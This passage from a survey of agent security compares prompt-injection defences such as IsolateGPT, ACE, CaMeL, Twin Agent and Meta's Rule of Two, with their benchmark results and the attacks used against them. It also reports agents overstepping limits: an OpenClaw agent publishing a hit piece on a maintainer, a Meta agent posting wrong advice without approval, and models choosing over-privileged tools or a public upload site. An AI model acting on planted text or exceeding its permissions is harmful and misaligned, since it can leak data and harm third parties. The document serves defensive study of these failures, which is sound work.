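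Iyer and Babu state that their method does not prevent misuse of a tool, or bad arguments to it, once the tool has been legitimately authorised. Their own example shows how this could happen. An agent has to read an email and then send one. The sending tool appears only after the agent has read the first email and the system has confirmed the recipient from verified information. By then, any text an attacker planted in the first email is in the context and can influence what the agent writes to the verified recipient.

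To prevent this, something outside the model would have to keep each handle tied to its purpose, as the compiler's instructions did. The runtime could use the tax folder and the forum in separate contexts, so that the model never chooses between them. It could also track where each piece of data came from and refuse to post anything from the tax folder. Either way, somebody must first decide that these two handles should be kept apart, because a capability system can reliably enforce that decision but cannot make it.

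## IsolateGPT and its successors, which give tools separate contexts

IsolateGPT separates every app from every other, which is the simplest way to decide which tools to keep apart. Wu and colleagues posted the design in 2024 and published it in 2025. In their design, an app is a tool or set of tools from one provider, such as an email service, together with a written description for the model. Each app runs in its own "spoke", with its own language model and memory. A central "hub" receives the user's requests and controls everything that passes between spokes.

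### One email through the hub

Suppose a user asks the system to email John Doe a report stored in the cloud. In a shared context, the model sees the descriptions of both the drive and email apps, fetches the report from the drive, and calls the email app to attach it. Only the model's judgement controls what passes from one app to the other. If the model has just read an email containing a request for other documents, it can use similar calls to send them to a stranger.

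In IsolateGPT, the request takes a longer route:

1. The hub's planner, a language model, picks email as the main app and the drive as a helper.
2. With the user's permission, the hub starts the email spoke and gives it the request and any data it needs.
3. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a stored file. It has no access to the drive, so its spoke asks the hub for that function, and the hub replies with the format that the request and the answer must follow.
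4. The email spoke sends its request in that format. The user approves it, and the hub passes it to the drive spoke.
5. The drive spoke fetches the report, and the hub passes it back, again with the user's approval.
6. The user confirms the email before it goes out.

Ordinary programs called operators carry the messages. They follow fixed steps and drop any message in the wrong format, so planted text cannot make them do anything else. A correctly formatted message may still contain a harmful sentence, so the user has to approve it. A user who has granted nothing in advance may have to give five approvals for this one email. Users can avoid most of these by granting lasting permissions, but irreversible actions such as sending still need confirmation.

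The hub also compares each request with its initial plan and adds a warning if the plan did not include that exchange. Wu and colleagues tested this with a malicious email containing instructions to send out documents from the drive and delete the evidence. The shared version did both. In IsolateGPT, the email spoke had to request access to the drive, which required the user's consent, and the theft failed.

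Wu and colleagues did not try to protect an app from text that the app itself reads, so an email app can still leak mail on its own, much as Gemini's calendar could leak meetings.

### What IsolateGPT's tests measured

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against IsolateGPT and a version of the same system whose tools share a context. The attacks succeeded against the shared version 20.2% of the time. IsolateGPT showed a permission request, always with a warning, in 7.6% of the attacks. That figure doesn't measure how often people would heed the warning.

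The researchers ran 103 ordinary requests through both versions to see whether isolation made the system less useful. On the 42 requests that needed no app, the two versions' answers were about equally close to the reference answers. The table gives the other results, with average times.

| Kind of request | Number | Correct, shared | Correct, isolated | Time, shared | Time, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
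| No app | 42 | – | – | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 20 | 100% | 100% | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several apps | 20 | 100% | 100% | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several apps exchanging data | 21 | 95% | 95% | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Isolation added less than 30% to the time taken for 75.73% of the 103 requests. That figure depends heavily on the mix of requests, because 62 of them used one app or none, which left little to isolate. The average time roughly doubled for the 41 requests that used several apps, which are the ones that matter for bundling. The slowest tenth of all requests took more than twice as long as in the shared version.

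Nearly all the extra time went into planning and memory, because each spoke made its own plan after the hub had made one. The spokes also started from nothing in every test, and keeping them running would save some of that time. But the researchers granted all permissions automatically, so a real user would also spend time reading and answering permission prompts. On a tenth of the requests, they found isolation cost 1.85 times as much.

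The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models are faster and much cheaper, so isolation probably adds far less time and expense now. The ratio between the isolated and shared versions may not have fallen as much, because the shared version would benefit from a newer model too.

### ACE and planning without seeing the apps

In one demonstration by Wu and colleagues, a dishonest ride-hailing app tried to make the system add $10 to a rival app's fare. The attack succeeded when the apps shared a context and failed in IsolateGPT. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) later got the same kind of attack to work against IsolateGPT. The hub contained another language model, which read each app's output before choosing the next step, and the dishonest app's output caused this model to report an inflated fare for the rival. Although the apps had separate contexts, the hub brought their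 outputs together, as Gemini's orchestrator had.

The planner had a similar weakness because it read the apps' descriptions. The dishonest app's description could include an instruction to leave out the rival, and the user then saw only one fare. In a third attack, an app's output led the hub to abandon the task before calling the honest app.

ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, avoids these attacks by planning from the user's request alone. The first model gets no information about the installed apps and writes a short program that uses imaginary ones. For a request to summarise a file, the program might use one app that loads documents and another that summarises text. A second stage matches each imaginary app with an installed one, and considers each possible pair separately so that no app's description can exclude another app. Ordinary code then checks the plan against the user's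 rules. It would reject, for example, a plan that passes financial data to an email app cleared only for personal data. Finally, each app runs in its own container. The system passes on each app's output as a fixed type, such as a number or text, and never puts it into a planning model's context.

In 1,054 test attacks, ACE never ran the app that the attacker wanted, mostly because ACE makes its plan in advance and the plan has no step for that app. A dishonest ride-hailing app that is part of the plan can still misreport its own fare.

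The best pair of models completed 75.2% of the tasks, while GPT-4o alone completed 47.2%. With the best pair, ACE found the right installed app in 82.1% of cases, and 91.7% of those ran without error. Most failures therefore came from the matching stage, where the hypothetical app in the plan did not match a real one closely enough. The user must also label every source of private data, because the check cannot detect leaks of unlabeled data.

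### CaMeL and the origin of each value

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, also plans before reading outside text, but its planner knows which tools it has. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it extends the "dual LLM" design he proposed two years earlier. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call, while a quarantined model with no tools reads outside text. The system stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as "email summary 1", and the privileged model can use those names without seeing the text behind them.

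This arrangement protects the plan but not the data. In Willison's account, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and a planted sentence could make it return a stranger's address instead. The assistant would then send the document to the stranger while still following the original plan.

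CaMeL therefore adds information-flow tracking, which uses labels to follow data through the system. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter, which runs the program, labels each value with its source and the people who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the label. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny", as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, though they are not capabilities in the operating-system sense.

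| Step in the plan | Relevant label | Policy decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the meeting notes | Notes may contain outside text | Allow |
| Quarantined model extracts the address and document name | Both come from the notes | No tool to check |
| Fetch the document | Its contents are private | Allow |
| Send the document to the address | The address comes from the notes | Allow if the user already trusts the address, otherwise ask |

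Labels like these could keep the tax folder's contents out of the club forum in the earlier example, but complete tracking is hard. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to compare several such designs. Without labels, an injected instruction can make the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, which the plan then sends. Labels on data prevent this, but a plan's actions may also depend on a private value. An outsider who sees which action occurred learns something about that value, even if the value itself never leaves the system.

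In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a gap of this kind in CaMeL. Suppose a program emails an outsider unless a switch is on, and an earlier line turns the switch on if the owner's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, that line never runs, so CaMeL does not mark the switch as depending on the balance. It sends the email, and the outsider can infer that the balance is high. This leak reveals only one fact and needs an unusual plan, so it is much less serious than forwarding a whole mailbox. But Garby and colleagues also point out that CaMeL retries failed plans outside the part that tracks labels, and an attacker could in principle use the retries to extract a secret bit by bit.

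### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Several groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in which some of the text the agent reads contains planted instructions. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defence, the agent completed 61.9% of the tasks, and 41.5% of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9% of the tasks. To save computing time, they let the planner try three times instead of ten. They report that the agent completed about 35% of the tasks with CaMeL in the original paper, so the smaller number of attempts explains little of the drop.

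*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result, with 29 of 97 ordinary tasks completed and none of 629 attacks successful. The SecureClaw system itself, which lets the agent choose each tool call after seeing the last result, completed 59 of the 97 tasks. Few attacks on it succeeded, though CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate in the comparison.

Garby and colleagues measured the effect of CaMeL's policy separately from that of its two models. They ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2. With the policy checks off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs (67%), and one attack succeeded in 240 completed runs. With the checks on, it completed 18 of 48 (38%), and none of 231 attacks succeeded. Sixteen tasks are too few for precise figures, but completions also fell to 18 of 48 with a second model, MiMo-v2.5.

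The policy blocked nearly half of the otherwise successful work and prevented very few attacks. That looks like a poor trade-off, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the policy because most of the tests didn't need it. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, Garby and colleagues found that the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan, so planning first was enough. Only the other 47 tested what happens when the plan already contains the tool that the attacker wants to misuse.

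The attacks were also fixed in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so a low success rate for that attack is weak evidence that a defence works. When another model rewrote the attacks after seeing which ones worked, the success rate against one injection filter on GPT-4o-mini rose from zero to 28%. Rewording does not help in the same way against CaMeL, because its policy checks where a value came from, not how the text is worded. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in these tests, but it also reduced ordinary task success the most on four of the five models.

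CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. The plans can become very long when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner has to plan in advance for every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner wrote about three times as many tokens as all the quarantined models combined.

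### Letting a short hint through

Some tasks are impossible if the acting model receives no information from outside text. Hu and colleagues gave agents 232 bug reports from real software projects and planted instructions in them to create or delete a file. The undefended agent, on GPT-5.2, followed the planted instructions 97% of the time. That rate is far higher than most others for recent models, probably because a coding agent is supposed to take direction from a bug report. The researchers then split the agent in two, so that the half with the shell had no access to the report or to any output from the half that read it. This stopped every attack, but the agent fixed no bugs because the half with the shell had no information about them.

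Hu and colleagues' own design, Twin Agent, allows limited communication between the two halves. An Explore Agent reads the report, and a Safe Agent takes the actions. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far and, at each step, may send a hint of at most 100 characters about what the Safe Agent needs to know next. A detector screens the hint, and the Safe Agent is instructed to treat it as information, not as a command. The table shows Hu and colleagues' results against fixed attacks.

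| Test and model | Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | None | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Strict separation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

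These results are among the best published for separating an agent's contexts, because the agent lost almost no ability on average. Bug fixing cost about twice as much as with the undefended agent. On AgentDojo, success on chat tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, but it rose in the other three areas.

Twin Agent's security is less certain than CaMeL's because it assumes that nobody can fit a successful attack into a short hint. Hu and colleagues tested this assumption with an attack designed for Twin Agent. They always got the Explore Agent to pass on a malicious hint, and in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7%) the Safe Agent eventually acted on one. None of the 11 attacks worked again in five repeat runs, so the failures seem partly due to chance, but an attacker who can file many bug reports may need only one success. The Safe Agent also reads the project's files directly, and these could contain malicious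 instructions if the project accepts code from strangers.

Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, first tests and corrects its program on invented data, so outside text cannot influence the corrections, and then runs the finished program on the real accounts. The planner can write exceptions into the program that allow particular pieces of outside data to enter sensitive calls, and an auditor can find each exception there. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Garby and colleagues also proved, in the proof-checking language Lean, that labelled data cannot escape through gaps like the one with the switch. The proof does not cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes, and each exception deliberately weakens the protection for the data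 it names.

### When separate agents pass requests to one another

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each one uses CaMeL. They built a system with one agent that read a database of job applicants, another that sent messages, and an orchestrator that gave both of them work. Each used CaMeL, without additional policies on data. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service.

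A planted instruction in the database did not change the plans of the first agent or the orchestrator, since neither planner saw it. But the orchestrator put the summary into its written request to the messaging agent, and the text lost its label in the process. The messaging agent therefore treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

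The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels on the data. On their extended version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The fault was therefore rare in the benchmark, though an attacker who knows how the agents are connected could deliberately exploit it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

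### Tasks in which outside text has to choose the next step

Ma and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. A user who gives a new address and asks the agent to update it has specified everything. A user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file has chosen the action but left the amount and recipient to the file. A user who asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list has not chosen an action. The standard attack on GPT-4o-mini without a defence succeeded in 87.5% of the tasks that left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds.

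Separation works well for the first kind of task because the planner can write the whole program before the system reads any outside text. In the second kind, the program is still fixed, but the recipient comes from a file, and the system has to apply a policy to determine whether to trust the recipient. The system can ask the user, who may have no other record of the right account number to check against.

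The third kind of task conflicts with planning in advance. Ma and colleagues found that on such tasks, two defences which restrict an agent to actions derived from the user's request often left it able only to read. That stopped most attacks, but it also meant the agent could not, for example, carry out the items on a to-do list. Garby and colleagues saw the opposite when they asked CaMeL, with its policy checks off, to follow the instructions in a file. The planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. This was a sensible approach, but it gave the file's author as much control as an undefended agent would have given them, and an attack succeeded.

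Randori's two failures came from a similar task. The user asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request, which the agent followed as the user had asked. Blocking all payments based on files would have prevented the theft, but it would also have blocked the legitimate version of the task. No label can distinguish the two versions, because both requests come from the same file.

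Product designers sometimes exaggerate how many tasks need a shared context. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) explains that apps in ChatGPT share a context so that the model can combine their results, such as prices from a hotel app and a rewards app. It describes comparing these prices as impossible with isolated contexts. But two isolated apps could each return a price as a number, and ordinary code could compare the numbers. A dishonest app could lie about its own price, but a number can't contain an instruction to change the other app's price.

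An owner can also narrow an open task before the agent reads anything. For example, the owner might ask the agent only to add a list's appointments to a private calendar, rather than to do everything on the list. A planted item could then lead to a false appointment but not a payment. The owner would have to handle the other items separately, which makes handing over the list somewhat less convenient.

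## The Rule of Two and other ways to divide tools by risk

Systems such as CaMeL and Twin Agent keep text from strangers away from an agent's powerful tools, but few owners could set one up. Someone connecting tools to an agent needs a simpler rule that they can apply by reading down a list. The best-known rules of this kind count how many dangerous properties one session combines.

### From the lethal trifecta to the Rule of Two

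In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving an agent private data, outside text and a way to send data out all at once, the three conditions for a leak described earlier. He counted almost any web request as a way to send data out, since even loading an image or showing the user a link can carry data to an attacker's server. Companies had usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the way out. No company can do that for users who combine tools from several providers, so he advised those users to avoid combining all three.

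The trifecta describes theft, but an agent can also delete files or spend money on a stranger's instructions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these harms too. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

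Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a booking or a setting. An agent that needs all three properties must either start a new session with a fresh context or work under supervision, with a person or some other reliable check approving its actions.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, it has B and C. If it reads everything but sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, it has A and B. If it runs in a test environment with no real data, it has A and C, but is of little use as an email assistant. The version with trusted senders depends on knowing who wrote a message, so it would still accept mail from a criminal who had taken over a trusted sender's account.

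A session's properties can also change while it runs. In Meta's example, an agent browses the open web with A and C, then loses its ability to communicate and gains access to internal systems. Meta calls this a one-way switch. It cannot be reversed because text the agent has read stays in its context, so a session that has read a stranger's web page keeps A, and one that has read a private file keeps B. C depends only on which tools the agent has now, so it is the only property a program can still remove. Once a session has both A and B, the agent cannot safely regain C until it restarts with an empty context.

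### An agent that posts, reads mail and has a shell

Suppose an agent reads a social feed and posts to it, reads and sends its owner's mail, and runs shell commands on the owner's computer. The mail tools alone give it all three properties. The owner could divide the work into three sessions.

| Session | Tools | Properties | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Reads all mail, writes drafts | A and B | The owner sends each draft |
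| Social | Reads the feed, posts | A and C | Posts cannot draw on mail or files |
| Work | Shell and private files, no web or incoming mail | B and C | The owner must bring in anything from outside |

An owner who only posts announcements and never needs the feed could instead move posting into the work session, which would still have only B and C. The shell's properties depend on where it runs. In an empty virtual machine without credentials, it exposes no private data, so an agent could use it to unpack a stranger's attachment.

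Requests that need all three capabilities are difficult to handle under the rule. To enter an emailed invoice in the accounts, for example, an agent has to read external email, open a private file and change it. The owner must either supervise that session or check the figures and copy them over by hand. For someone who makes several such requests a day, supervision soon becomes routine.

The three sessions must also be isolated from each other, because the rule counts properties only within a session. A shared memory file can carry a stranger's text from one session to another, as the Moltbook replica showed. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a check for this. Parisel draws a company's agents as a graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads or the two can communicate directly. He keeps only the arrows between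 agents whose combined permissions span enough of the company's systems to pass a threshold. Cline's bot and its nightly release job would have been candidates for such an arrow, because the bot could write to the cache that the job read.

Only an illustrative example supports the theory, and the company has to choose the threshold. But an owner with three sessions can do the useful part on paper by listing what each session can write and checking whether another session reads it.

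### Two posts that did harm without an injection

Meta acknowledges that its Rule of Two does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false statements in its answers. Early in 2026, two agents caused trouble just by publishing text, and no one has reported a prompt injection in either case.

In February, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the code. The project requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and he had written up the task as practice for beginners. The agent responded with a 1,100-word blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which he considers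 good evidence that it was running on its own.

The agent's anonymous operator later came forward. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he had given it an isolated virtual machine, its own accounts and very little guidance. Its personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. He claims he did not request the post or read it before it was published. Shambaugh believes him, but a record of regular activity cannot show whether someone asked for the attack beforehand.

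In Meta's terms, this agent had A and C. It read what strangers wrote and it published posts on a public blog, but nothing in the operator's account suggests that it could reach private data. The virtual machine protected the operator's files but not Shambaugh, who had never agreed to deal with the agent. Meta expects an injection against an email assistant with A and C to have "no meaningful impact". That is true in a test environment, but an agent with a public blog can hurt people who have no connection with its owner. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side.

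The other case happened in March at Meta itself. An engineer used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, based partly on an internal incident report, reports that the agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that the answer was wrong and was meant only for the engineer. An employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, though a spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data.

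The Rule of Two would probably also have allowed this. The question came from a colleague, so a developer could reasonably have treated it as trusted input, which leaves the agent with at most B and C. Meta's example of an agent with B and C is a coding agent that works on internal systems with as little human intervention as possible.

### What a risk tier should follow

Both agents misused an ability that most people would consider much less risky than shell access. The table shows whether different ways of assigning risk tiers would have required approval for either post. These are judgements, since the public accounts leave out many details of both systems.

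| Basis for the tier | Forum post at Meta | Blog post about Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
| Type of tool | Only if every post needs approval | Only if every post needs approval |
| Private data in the message | No, it was technical advice | Apparently not |
| Audience | Yes, it reached a forum instead of one engineer | Yes, it was public and named a person |
| Whether someone can undo the call | No, someone can delete a post | No, someone can delete a post |
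| Whether someone can undo the effects | Yes, if the developer foresaw them | Yes, if the developer foresaw them |

Tool type is a poor guide to risk because the same tool can send a message to one colleague or to the whole internet. Owners care most about the lasting effect, but a program cannot easily predict what readers will do with a post. It can, however, check the audience before making the call. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a check in the company's coding agent. Before the agent uploads code, a classifier determines whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine in one place may be a leak in another.

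However, audience is of little use for classifying other tools. Deleting a database has no audience, and an agent can lose money by paying a reputable company. The best basis is therefore the worst lasting effect a particular call could have, given its destination and the data it carries. Because this assigns tiers to calls rather than tools, one tool can fall into several tiers. An agent might send a reply to its owner without review, a reply to a work forum after a quick check, and a public post about a named person only after a careful reading.

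OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*, a guide for companies published in August 2026, comes close to this. It recommends sorting actions by impact and notes that searching a service's records, changing them, sending them outside and administering the service carry different risks, even though one connection may allow all four. It also tells companies to review tools in combination, and warns about pairing sensitive data with a way to send messages, or a shell with unrestricted network access. Unlike Meta, OpenAI sets no maximum number of properties.

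The guide also introduces the maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. By this measure, the agent at Meta could do very little, since an employee had to choose to follow its advice. Meta's spokesperson defended the agent similarly, saying that further checks by the employee would have avoided the incident. That may be fair about responsibility, but it understates the risk, because the employee's decision was based on the agent's text and so was hardly independent of the agent.

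### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

Even well-designed tiers leave some agents with both weak and strong tools for the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose the weaker tool when it is good enough. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. In each, the agent gets a task and six tools, three with modest permissions and three with excessive ones. For example, a question about a calendar might come with a tool that reads the calendar and another that reads the whole workspace, including mail and files. Two models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six tools could complete the task, so the agent never needed a stronger one.

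The researchers also made the weaker tools fail temporarily, with faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. An agent had five turns, and it failed the test if it used a stronger tool before trying every weaker one.

The table shows five of the eleven models, with some overall rates calculated from the published breakdown. Each of the last three columns covers scenarios in which the stronger tools were excessive in one way.

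| Model | All scenarios | Administrator-level access | Skips safety checks | Affects more users or systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 45.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 37.4% |

About nine in ten of GPT-5.2's lapses came after a weaker tool had failed. It chose a stronger tool at once in only five scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in another 13, and after trying two in 35 more. The test is strict, because a sensible person might also try something else after two connection errors. But temporary errors are common in real work, and an agent that responds to them by switching to more powerful tools will eventually do so where it can cause harm.

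Anthropic's staff have seen this in practice. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. In another case, someone asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop it from using unnecessarily strong tools. When Yang and colleagues tested a version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B trained this way, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily strong tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer weaker tools helped somewhat, though less once tools began to fail. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% of scenarios with little loss of general ability. These were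 small models in a simulation, and the best current models would probably do much better, but withholding the stronger tool ensures that an agent cannot choose it.

### Hiding a tool until the task needs it

The system that Iyer and Babu built hides risky tools until they are needed and authorised. It sorts tools into three tiers. Tools that only read are low risk. Tools that make reversible changes to the user's own data, such as moving a file, are medium risk. A tool is high risk if its effects are irreversible, if outsiders can see them or if it transfers money. Two people labelled the tools and used the higher label wherever they disagreed.

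The system then looks for the cheapest route to the user's goal:

cost of a route = number of steps + λ × total risk

Low-, medium- and high-risk steps have risk scores of 0, 1 and 4, and λ sets how cautious the system is. At the default, λ = 2, one high-risk step adds a penalty of 8 to a route, so the system will prefer a safer route up to seven steps longer. Lowering λ to 0.5 made the system less useful but no less safe. It chose short routes through risky tools, then withheld those tools because nobody had authorised them, and half of the tasks that needed an authorised tool failed.

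The benchmark had 100 tools and 182 tasks. An agent with access to everything was offered an average of 26 medium- or high-risk tools at each step. With the default setting, it was offered an average of 0.18 and still finished every task. Iyer and Babu also ran 240 attacks against each of seven commercial and open models. With a filter based only on what the task needed, the models called the attacker's chosen tool 25% of the time. With the risk check added, they never called it, though this took about 17% more tokens.

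The zero follows from the design, because the surrounding program blocks calls to hidden tools. The 25% is also weak evidence about the models, because all seven had exactly that rate, which matches the share of test tasks that Iyer and Babu had built with a tempting shortcut through a risky tool. The experiment shows that the filter works as intended when the labels are right and nobody can forge an authorisation.

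Getting the labels right would be hard outside a benchmark. Someone has to record what each tool requires, what it changes and who may authorise it, and the MCP census found more than 12,000 tools from providers who can alter them at any time. Like MCP's risk hints, the labels treat every reading tool as harmless, including feed readers. The labels and Meta's Rule of Two would work well together. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that tiers for single tools miss dangerous combinations, which the Rule of Two was designed to catch. The Rule of Two alone would let an agent with only B and C keep a delete command throughout a task that never needs one.

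### Who approves the remaining actions

Every scheme so far leaves some actions for a person to approve, and people are bad at this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines "approval fatigue" as the tendency to stop paying attention after many requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts are surely harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

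Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode classifier, which approves or blocks actions automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

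Fatigue explains only part of the result. Even early in a session, about five testers in six approved the command, so showing fewer prompts would not be enough. Some testers may not have understood the command. They also had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, and people guarding their own files might well be more careful. Anthropic had a commercial reason to find that its automatic check was better. Still, the gap is so large that these objections are unlikely to explain all of it.

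The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding a person to the classifier would have barely raised the number stopped, to 943, or 89.6%.

This is a problem for the Rule of Two, which allows an agent to have all three properties if it is supervised. Supervision gives little protection if a tired owner just clicks "approve". Meta says its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning, and that approval is poorly suited to background work. It also accepts other reliable checks in place of a person, and is researching agents that could oversee other agents.

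How reliable a classifier needs to be depends on the danger. Catching 89% of an agent's own mistakes is a large improvement on what people managed. But an attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds, and in 2025 Willison called even a 95% detection rate a failing grade for security. Anthropic reports better results against injection. In tests by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks at all, so most of the protection comes from the models rather than auto mode.

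In August 2026, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but wanted independent confirmation. He doubted that any classifier would recognise a malicious software package if a project's instructions presented it as a routine part of running the tests. He still preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

The approach in OpenAI's guide leaves people with fewer decisions to make. A company defines what a task covers, programs close to the affected system enforce the limits, and a person decides only when the agent is about to do something consequential. In one example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. The renewal waits for approval while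 routine invoices go through. The reviewer should see the proposed effect and the destination, since the reviewer can learn little from the name of a familiar service.

Under the Rule of Two, this agent would need supervision throughout, because it reads suppliers' documents, has access to company accounts and makes payments. A fixed payment limit might count as one of Meta's other reliable checks, in which case the two policies nearly agree. OpenAI offers no measurements of how well its approach works, but Anthropic's data gives it modest support. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern the quality of the plan rather than safety, but they show that people read plans.

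OpenAI also warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight. Before auto mode became the default in Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A company's security staff can forbid such settings, but the owner of a personal agent can change them at any time, and is most likely to do so in the middle of a task, when the prompts are most annoying.
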